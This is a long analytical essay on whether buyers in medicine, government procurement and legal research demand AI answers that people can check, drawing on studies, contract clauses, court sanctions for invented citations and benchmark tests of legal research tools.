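In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that people who demand explanations from AI are asking for something that medicine often can't provide and that has often misled doctors. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they use lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Other treatments had a convincing rationale but turned out to be useless or harmful.

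London concludes that putting explanation ahead of accuracy is unjustified where the causes are poorly understood, and that doing so may harm patients. He also warns that people may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes. He proposes instead to restrict each system to specific tasks for which testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate, readable model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals sent asthma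 patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have put them in great danger.

The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern and couldn't rule out others like it, so they judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. This is a clear case of people choosing a less accurate model because they could read it. They gave up a large amount of accuracy, a quarter of the neural network's advantage over guessing.

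Testing on past records wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the same pattern appears in the test data. A trial would have revealed it, but only by sending some asthma patients home. London could answer that the model accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care. That is fair, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in this case the researchers noticed because they could read a model.

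Readable models also sacrifice less accuracy than they used to. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up separate curves for each input and for some pairs of inputs, so that a doctor can inspect and correct each one. On their pneumonia data it had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a standard opaque method. London's choice between accuracy and explanation may not arise for tables of patient data, much as monotonicity constraints barely reduce the accuracy of lenders' models on large datasets. Images and free text are harder because they don't have a short list of inputs to draw curves for.

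Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022) raise a different objection in *Machine learning in medicine: should the pursuit of enhanced interpretability be abandoned?* They argue that the rules for medical liability and negligence assume a human made the decision, and that testing a model as if it were a drug doesn't settle who is responsible when it is wrong. They also think biases are easier to find and reduce in models that people can explain. The pneumonia case supports the second claim, but mainly for specialists who examine a model before anyone uses it, because a doctor who sees one patient at a time is much less able to find biases.

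### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

The most informative experiment for doctors in that position is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. The clinicians read case descriptions with chest X-rays, first without AI predictions and then with them. Some predictions came from a standard model, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

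Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| AI predictions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations undid about a fifth of the damage from the biased model, though that could have been chance. If the averages are accurate, unexplained AI would help overall as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions were biased, and adding explanations would raise that limit to about 33%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but the study can't establish that it is real. The clinicians also saw only written cases, and might be more careful with real patients.

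In an earlier experiment, explanations seemed to make clinicians' decisions worse. Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression and asked them to choose a drug. Some descriptions came with a recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The researchers scored the choices against an expert consensus. The recommendations didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, and wrong recommendations with short, easily understood explanations significantly reduced it compared with no AI.

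Language models can make the same problem worse, because they can produce fluent, persuasive arguments for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from ChatGPT on six cases. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI, the doctors given the flawed advice scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the others. No group received the advice without its reasoning, so the study can't show whether the reasoning helped or hurt.

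These experiments mostly tested explainability, though. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows the doctor which area influenced the model, but the doctor still has the original problem of deciding whether that patch shows pneumonia. The kidney program in the FDA's example produces output that the doctor can check against the patient's record and the guideline. An experiment that planted errors in that kind of output and counted how many doctors found them would provide much better evidence about the value of legibility.

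Companies may have a reason to provide explanations even if the explanations don't make doctors more accurate. Chanda and colleagues tested a system that explained its skin cancer diagnoses in terms dermatologists use (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). Compared with AI that gave no explanations, it significantly increased 116 clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A hospital that bought whichever version its doctors preferred would probably get the one with explanations, but might catch no more errors than before.

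## What governments require from AI suppliers

A government can write its own terms and turn away suppliers who refuse them, whereas a hospital mostly chooses among products already on sale. A government also has good reason to want answers people can check, because officials use AI in decisions that citizens can challenge. Public purchasing is therefore a good place to look for demand for legibility.

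### The White House memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, has issued three memoranda on AI since April 2025. Its director, Russell Vought, signed all of them.

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies use AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies with "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, must provide human oversight, offer a remedy or appeal to the people affected, and stop using systems that don't comply. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. These duties fall on the agency. Checkable recommendations would help an official oversee a benefits system, but the agency can comply without them by training the official and providing a way to override the software.

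M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies buy AI. It tells them to let suppliers do their own testing where appropriate, according to *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026). The alliance is a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), has the most detailed list of what suppliers must hand over. It implements the July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request four things: an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break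 either requirement. Agencies can ask for test results and other details if they want more assurance, but they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask for product features that make a model cite its sources, but doesn't require them to. Nothing else in the memorandum would help an official check a particular answer. Political bias tests are also optional, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that suppliers had to measure and disclose bias. Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum for letting suppliers evaluate themselves.

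### The General Services Administration's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, initially asked for much more. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered individual outputs. A system that reasoned, searched for documents or acted as an agent would have had to summarize the steps between the question and the answer, explain why it passed work to a particular model, and link to its sources with relevant excerpts.

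| Supplier provides | M-26-04, always | M-26-04, if the agency asks | GSA's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Use policy, card, user guides | Training steps affecting factual accuracy, system prompts, filters | Existing documents on decision logic, known biases and limitations |
| Test results | Often some benchmark scores on the card | Bias tests and further benchmark scores | Performance figures, and tools for the government to run its own tests |
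| Logs | None | None | Tools for recording all processing of government data |
| Help with individual outputs | A way to report bad outputs | Features that cite sources | Summaries of steps, source links and excerpts |

An official might ask whether a contractor can claim $240 for a hotel room. A system that met the draft's terms would answer yes, link to the travel rules, and show the sentence that sets the limit at $250. The official could check this in seconds. The summary of steps would be less useful, because it might state that the system had looked up the limit and compared it with the claim, which would sound just as good if the limit were out of date.

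Speakers at a GSA listening session in July raised the same problem. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they argued that summaries alone may give a false sense of security and that the model's unsummarized reasoning would be better. The OpenAI experiment is a reason to doubt that remedy, since the model trained only for correct answers wrote out steps that people could hardly follow.

A supplier could meet these terms without changing its model, by using search software to provide the links and excerpts and a second model to write the summaries. Elsewhere in the draft, GSA banned systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies, but specified that suppliers didn't have to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. The revised draft of June 2026 kept that exemption and let suppliers withhold source code, weights and trade secrets, according to *GSA Proposes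 Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

The June draft also made checking harder in one respect. To protect government data, it required that processing be automated, with no human review of the content, and that audit logs not capture the data. Such a log can show that the system processed a file at 10:15, but an investigator would need the agency's own copy of the question and answer to find out what went wrong. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that the draft didn't settle whether people could review outputs for accuracy.

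The contractors' larger objection was that they had no power over the companies that build the models. Most of them resell a model or build software around one, and the Coalition says that the major developers offer standard terms and won't negotiate. Contractors therefore couldn't compel a developer to disclose intermediate steps. The draft also required continuous improvement in areas like trustworthiness and bias. The Coalition argued that this requirement, read literally, would force contractors to maintain a separate government version of each commercial model.

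BSA warned that complying with the terms on truthfulness and neutrality could reduce performance and accuracy, but it gave no figures. The terms it objected to also don't require checkable answers.

GSA issued the final clause in the autumn, with an effective date of 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature, including chatbots, agents and document tools, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes but doesn't mention the step summaries, so it is unclear whether the final clause still requires them.

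The final clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Admitting uncertainty can help an official decide which answers to check, but doesn't make them easier to check. The government also keeps the right to run automated tests for truthfulness, bias and safety. Those tests can measure how often the model is right (p in the buyer's formula) but not how many of its mistakes an official would catch (d).

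Another term discourages suppliers from accepting a legibility cost. Will reports that contractors must notify the government within seven days of a material change that degrades the performance or truthfulness of outputs. Suppose a developer retrains its model so that officials catch 90% of its errors instead of 50%, but accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Undetected errors would fall from 10% of answers to 2.5%, yet the contractor would have to report the change as a deterioration. If the developer made the opposite change, the rule would not require the contractor to report that answers had become harder to check.

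### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada requires explanations of individual decisions, and fuller ones when the decision matters more. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, makes federal departments complete a questionnaire about each planned system. The score places the system at one of four levels, based on effects that range from brief and easily reversed to permanent.

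At level I, the original directive accepted a general explanation of common results, such as an FAQ page. At level II, a person refused a benefit or service could request an explanation. At levels III and IV, the department had to send an explanation with every refusal, and a human had to make the final decision. Amendments in 2023 specified what an explanation should contain, including the criteria the system applied and the main factors behind the decision.

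This scale makes economic sense because L, the loss from an uncaught error, grows with the effect of the decision. But a list of principal factors is much like an American lender's reason codes, and a department could produce one for an opaque model with a post-hoc method such as SHAP. The directive's provisions for outside experts are stronger. It requires peer review for systems above level I, and the government must keep the right to access and test a supplier's proprietary software.

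Compliance is hard to measure. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario listed 303 automated tools in the federal government, when departments had published only 18 impact assessments. The gap overstates noncompliance, because many of those tools don't make or support decisions about individuals, and the directive doesn't apply to systems that predate it. Still, an applicant who wanted to look up the system behind a refusal would often have found no published assessment.

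Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, launched in 2021, public bodies publish a record of each tool that influences decisions about the public or deals with them directly. The record describes the tool's purpose, supplier, data, technical design, risks and human oversight. It doesn't give individuals an explanation and, like the American model cards for hospital software, can't show whether the tool was right about a particular person.

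The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025, although 37% of the 87 public bodies in a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office had deployed AI. Departments have published more since. A supplier would have little reason to redesign a model for a rule that requires only a description and that its customers were slow to follow.

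### The Houston teachers' case

The Houston Independent School District in Texas bought a system whose results nobody could check and used its scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS, uses past test results to predict how well each teacher's pupils should do, then attributes any difference to the teacher. When pupils with a predicted average of 60 score 57, the teacher looks ineffective, but only if 60 was the right prediction.

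SAS treated its equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district didn't audit the scores. The district also told teachers that correcting one score would require paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let its procedural due-process claim go forward because teachers had no meaningful way to check SAS's calculation of their scores and could lose their jobs through an undetected mistake. He rejected other claims, including the argument that the system was too irrational to use. The ruling therefore supported a right to check the calculation but not a right to an accurate measure of teaching, and a correctly calculated score could still underrate a good teacher.

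Smith didn't order SAS to reveal anything, either. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets intact.

The district had already let its EVAAS contract with SAS lapse before the ruling, after its board split 3–3 in June 2016 on renewing it for about $680,000. In October 2017 the district settled the case by paying $237,000 towards the union's legal costs and promising not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores while those scores remained unverifiable.

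That promise is one of the clearest public demands for legibility, since a supplier whose scores teachers could verify would satisfy it. But there is no sign that SAS changed the model in response. With annual revenue of around $3 billion, SAS could afford to lose one school district and keep selling the same system to others.

### Is public spending large enough?

The largest government contracts for general-purpose models are also small compared with their developers' sales. In June 2025 the US Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, with work due to finish in July 2026, but the department committed only about $2 million at the start. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion by the end of 2025. Even if the full $200 million were paid in a single year, it would be at most 1% of that.

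Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025, GSA announced deals that gave them ChatGPT or Claude for $1 each for a year. The developers presumably hoped to charge more later, but a $1 payment can't compensate them for offering a less accurate model.

Given these figures, government payments are unlikely to cover the legibility cost in a developer's main product. If OpenAI made its main model easier to check and lost 1% of its other sales because the model was less accurate, the lost revenue would equal the Defense Department's maximum payment. Jan Leike feared a much larger loss of customers from a 10% performance tax.

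The government has more influence than its AI contracts alone give it, though. It spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts of all kinds. If 1% of that went to language models, it would be $7.5 billion, more than a third of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Companies such as Microsoft also sell agencies a lot of other software, and wouldn't want a dispute over AI terms to endanger those sales. Other buyers, such as hospitals or banks, may also copy a standard government clause instead of writing their own.

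But a large developer has shown it will give up the government's business over terms it dislikes. Anthropic, which had its own $200 million Defense Department agreement, refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted them available for all lawful purposes, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had put its annualized revenue at $14 billion earlier that month, so the full agreement was worth about 1.4% of a year's sales. GSA's first draft clause followed what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup" with the company. The dispute was about permitted uses, not whether officials could check the models' answers.

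### Models altered for government buyers

Developers have changed products for governments. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, announced in January 2025, lets agencies run its models in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, which gives them more control over security but doesn't change the models. Anthropic went further in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which it said refuse less often when working with classified material and better understand intelligence documents and important foreign languages.

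Political neutrality is a less certain case. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their models' political bias in autumn 2025, a few months after the executive order, and OpenAI reported that its newest models were less biased than earlier ones. The order may have encouraged this work, but Anthropic said it had been training its models to be even-handed since early 2024.

Claude Gov is the best evidence that a government can get a different model without accounting for a large share of a developer's revenue. Because a separate version doesn't change the main product, the developer only has to recover the cost of the extra training and doesn't risk its other sales. An agency could also ask for a version trained to help officials catch errors. The documentation rules in M-26-04 wouldn't prompt that request, and they don't apply to the national security systems for which Anthropic built Claude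 Gov.

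## Legal research tools and the duty to check citations

No rule governs how companies build the models in legal research software, but their customers have a strong reason to want checkable answers, because a lawyer who signs a court filing is personally responsible for its contents. If courts punish lawyers for mistakes their software makes, lawyers should be willing to pay for software whose mistakes they can find.

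### Punishments for invented cases

The best-known punishment came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury case in New York. The plaintiff's brief cited seven cases that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, whose supposed panel included a real appeals judge. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got a false confirmation. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

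The duty they broke was much older than ChatGPT. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered making lawyers certify that they had either avoided generative AI or had a human check its text. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) explains that the court dropped the idea because existing rules already required accurate filings. Florida's Supreme Court did spell the duty out, but like the Fifth Circuit, it didn't tell lawyers which software to use. In May 2026 it amended its rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

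Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the increase doesn't prove that lawyers are getting more careless.

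Most of these lawyers paid little or nothing. Only 158 of the 587 cases record a payment, and the median is $3,000. The largest American penalty in the database is $110,204, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), the court fined the lead lawyer $15,500, at $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented quotations. It also made him and the local lawyer pay $94,704 of the other side's legal fees, and dismissed their clients' claims for good. The judge reasoned that if lawyers knew the fine for each fake, some might decide that leaving their research to a chatbot was worth it.

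Other courts have gone beyond small fines. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months, mainly because they hadn't been honest about their mistakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October a New York judge who had already ended a case over invented citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them.

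The size of the penalty matters because checking is expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brief has 20 citations, each takes ten minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Checking then costs $1,000. If an unchecked brief has a 5% chance of leading to punishment, checking pays for itself only when the punishment costs the lawyer more than $20,000, which is far above the median penalty. If better software cuts each check to two minutes, checking costs $200 and pays for itself once the punishment costs more than $4,000.

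In this example, the software saves $800 a brief for a lawyer who always checks citations and nothing for one who never does. Liability therefore creates demand for legibility only among lawyers who take the duty to check seriously, or who fear losing a client or license more than they fear a $3,000 fine.

### How a tool links its answers to sources

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. In late 2023, both launched AI tools that answer from retrieved documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method works.

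Suppose a lawyer asks whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The software searches a database of cases and statutes for passages that resemble the question, often by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. It gives the question and the best matches to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The lawyer sees the answer with links to the documents.

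A link doesn't guarantee that the sentence beside it came from the linked document. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote some statements and then added citations in a second pass that left out cases Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, those citations are closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a record of where the answer came from. The tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing it, so the claims most likely to be false were the hardest to check.

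### What a lawyer can check quickly

The links make some errors very easy to find but hardly help with others.

| What the lawyer checks | How | An error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Look it up in any case database | *Varghese*, in the *Mata* brief |
| The quotation is real | Search the opinion for the words | Invented quotations from real cases |
| The case is still good law | Look for a warning flag | Reliance on an overruled case |
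| The case supports the claim | Read the relevant part | A brief that reverses what the court decided |
| Nothing important is missing | Repeat the research | A later case that changed the law |

Anyone can make the first two checks for free on Google Scholar or CourtListener, which publish court opinions. Software can also do much of this work, and Charlotin has built an automated reference checker. However, UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation.

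Elrod observes that the typical error has changed from a fake case to a false quotation or statement of law attributed to a real one. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) is a good example, because the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a Westlaw product. His briefs cited genuine authorities but included three invented quotations. They also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, when it had actually upheld that sentence. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

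The lawyer in *Farris* said he had worked for six hours on the first draft from CoCounsel, a tool from a trusted legal publisher. He didn't do the easiest check available, which was to search three sources for three quotations. That would have taken a few minutes, so the difficulty of checking can't explain why he missed them.

One lawyer isn't enough to show how often people open citations, and Westlaw and Lexis don't seem to have published figures for their users. Court records don't show this either, because they cover only the people who got caught. Vaquill found that courts named the tool in 117 of the American lawyers' cases. They named ChatGPT or another GPT model in about 57 of those, and a product sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. Linked citations clearly don't prevent all of these mistakes, but nobody can tell whether the links reduce them without knowing how many lawyers use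 each product.

Checking whether a case supports a claim takes longer, and an omission may leave no trace in the answer. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, Lexis's tool generated the false claim that courts still apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and Lexis displayed a positive symbol beside it. But that case described a Supreme Court decision that the Court overruled in 2022. A lawyer could confirm that the linked case existed, was good law and contained the rule, and still wrongly conclude that the rule applied.

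### The Stanford test of commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first systematic test of these products in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about particular places or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 were based on a false premise. They put each question to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had to answer without looking anything up.

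Three people with legal training graded all the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key claims. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade 85% of the time.

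The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and shows how often the remaining ones were hallucinations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and the links did lead to real documents, but that promise didn't cover what the tool said about them. In one answer, the Lexis tool linked to a real case as the notable work of Judge Luther Wilgarten, who never existed.

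The rates count a whole answer as a hallucination if it contains even one bad claim, so they don't measure how many individual citations failed. If a Westlaw answer made ten separate claims and each was equally likely to be wrong, a 44% chance of at least one error would mean that about 6% of the claims were wrong. A lawyer would have to check around 18 claims to find each error, and could easily stop after the first dozen were correct.

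Answer length also explains part of the difference between the tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's averaged 219. If errors were equally likely in every sentence, Lexis answers as long as Westlaw's would have contained an error about 31% of the time instead of 21%. Shorter answers also give the lawyer less to check, so a company could make its tool more legible just by shortening its answers.

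Magesh and colleagues also looked for the causes of each error, and some answers had several. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis's. In these cases the model often had a useful document but misread it, for instance by mistaking one side's argument for the court's decision. A link helps with this kind of error because the lawyer can open the document and check it.

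Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. In response to a question about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis's tool found a source on moral turpitude, a different idea with a similar name. A lawyer who opened that source might see that it matched the answer and not realize that the search had missed the right one. So although Lexis's tool was more accurate, a larger share of its errors may have been hard to catch by checking its links.

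The questions were deliberately difficult, so these aren't estimates of how often the tools failed in ordinary use. They are also old. Vaquill, which sells a rival service, says both companies have since released newer products and that it could find no independent retest commissioned by either. Vaquill is right that this leaves customers with very little evidence. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, so current error rates could be far lower.

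### A 2025 comparison with ChatGPT

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the most useful later test, compared three smaller legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions with model answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product each came from. A group of lawyers also answered the questions without generative AI.

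The legal products and ChatGPT were equally accurate, at 80%, but the legal products scored six points higher on average for citing relevant and valid sources. On accuracy, sources and presentation combined, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

Lawyers therefore have little reason to choose the legal products over ChatGPT for their accuracy, but they do have a reason to choose them for their sources. A Canadian commentary on Mondaq argues that the six points matter because lawyers have to verify what AI tells them. That is reasonable, though the score measured the quality of the sources, not how many errors a lawyer would catch by using them.

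The test may also have undervalued the legal products' links. To hide which product had written each answer, Vals AI removed links to the companies' own databases before grading. The graders saw only the links to public pages, while a practicing lawyer would have had both.

There are other reasons for caution. Companies could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI had a commercial relationship with at least one of those it tested. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were absent, so we can't tell from the test whether Westlaw or Lexis would have beaten ChatGPT. The answers also date from July 2025, so the results may not reflect how the tools perform now.

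### Does relying on retrieved sources cost accuracy?

Neither test found legal tools less accurate than models that don't have to link their answers to sources, as would be expected if linking carried a legibility cost like the one in the OpenAI experiment. In the 2024 test, retrieval reduced hallucinations compared with GPT-4 answering from memory, and in the 2025 test, the legal products matched ChatGPT. Retrieval gives the model better information, as it may for the cited-answer services doctors use, so answers can become both easier to check and more accurate.

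Neither comparison is quite a fair test of the legibility cost, though. In the 2025 comparison, ChatGPT searched the web by default, so both sides used retrieved documents. In the 2024 comparison, the whole product differed, not just the retrieval. To isolate the effect of restricting sources, somebody would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without the restriction.

The restriction can reduce coverage. Ask Practical Law AI drew only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions. Magesh and colleagues found that even with this restriction, the answers it did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The same was true of Westlaw's tool. Lexis's tool had access to a much broader collection of law and did better on both completeness and trustworthiness.

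Vals AI found a smaller version of the same problem. ChatGPT cited better sources than the legal products in only one category, questions that needed the most recent information. The legal companies often restrict their tools to their own databases to make citations more reliable, but those databases can be out of date.

ChatGPT also behaved differently when it couldn't find a document. It often admitted this but answered from its general knowledge anyway, and the graders sometimes gave it partial credit. That would probably suit a lawyer who wants a starting point, but one who is about to file a brief might prefer a refusal, because an answer without a source leaves all the checking to the lawyer. A benchmark that rewards such answers will understate how useful a tool that refuses to answer without a source is to a lawyer preparing to file.

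### Are lawyers paying for the links?

Lawyers pay far more for legal research tools than for a general chatbot. NexLaw's *The Honest Guide to Legal AI in 2026* puts CoCounsel at $428 or more per user each month and Lexis+ AI at $300 or more, with a Lexis subscription required. ChatGPT's first paid plan cost $20 a month when it launched in 2023. NexLaw competes with both legal products, and large firms negotiate their own prices, so these figures are rough.

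If a tool really saved $800 of checking on the invented brief with 20 citations, one brief a month would cover a $428 subscription. But that saving assumes the lawyer would otherwise spend ten minutes checking each citation. A lawyer using ChatGPT and a free case database might need only four minutes, and the subscription tool would then save $200 a brief.

Customers also pay for much more than links. Westlaw and Lexis contain editors' summaries, practice guides and systems that warn when a later case has undermined an earlier one. Court opinions are public, but this extra material belongs to the companies. Harvey, a legal AI company, moved into legal research only after it integrated its product with LexisNexis in June 2025, according to Legal IT Insider. Vals AI reports that many of the largest legal AI companies had announced similar content partnerships within a year. These AI companies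 evidently value the content, whether or not their customers value links to it.

It's hard to separate the two because some of the exclusive content exists for checking. Lexis's warning system, Shepard's, began in 1873 as a printed service that showed lawyers how later courts had treated a case, so lawyers have paid for help with verification for about 150 years. This is better evidence of demand for legibility than an AI company's advertising, but they were checking the law, not a model's answer.

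Thomson Reuters' purchase of Casetext for $650 million avoids part of this problem. Casetext had built legal research software on GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters already owned Westlaw, so it had little need for another collection of cases. It was presumably paying for the software, the staff and the customers. It is unclear how much of their value came from linked citations.

Adoption figures don't help much. Magesh and colleagues cite surveys from early 2024 in which 41 of the 100 largest American law firms had begun using some form of AI, and 35% of a wider group of 384 firms worked with at least one generative AI provider. Neither figure separates tools that link their answers to sources from those that don't. The cleanest evidence would come from a company that sold the same model and database at different prices with and without links, but no company seems to have tried this.

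Sellers clearly believe that lawyers want checkable answers. Thomson Reuters promises small firms that they can "cite with confidence", and LexisNexis built its advertising around linked citations. As with answer services for doctors, this demand has changed the products, but there is much less evidence that it changed the models. Westlaw's 2023 tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which OpenAI had built for general use. Alexi trained its product on case law, and Counsel Stack offers several specialized models, but this doesn't show that either company trained a model to make its errors easier to catch.

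Professional rules give lawyers only a weak reason to ask for such a model. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task, so a company could benefit from proving that its answers need less checking. But in *Farris* the Sixth Circuit told lawyers to examine every citation they present, even when a trusted company supplies the tool. A firm that follows this advice can use any model it likes and buy a separate citation checker.

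## What buyers say they want and what they choose

Experiments that make people trade explanations against accuracy or money can get closer to measuring what checkable answers are worth to buyers, which the prices of legal research tools don't reveal. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express in surveys and hypothetical choices, from revealed preferences, which they show through choices with real consequences. Most of the evidence here is about stated preferences, and nearly all of it concerns explainability, not legibility.

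### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first five, people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the last two, they moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Negative slider scores mean a preference for accuracy.

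| People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170 Americans | 20 uses of AI, from parole reviews to organizing pictures | Median of 4 |
| 258 Americans (representative) | The same uses | Average of 3.70 |
| 246 Britons (representative) | The same uses | Average of 3.68 |
| 84 Americans | Five uses, such as allocating vaccines and hiring | 0.85 higher when stakes were high, 0.49 higher when resources were scarce |
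| 261 Americans (representative) | The five uses, with accuracy from 60% to 90% | At least 3.72 at every level of accuracy |
| 112 Americans | The five uses, on the slider | −0.36 |
| 1,344 Americans (representative) | The five uses, on the slider | −0.32 |

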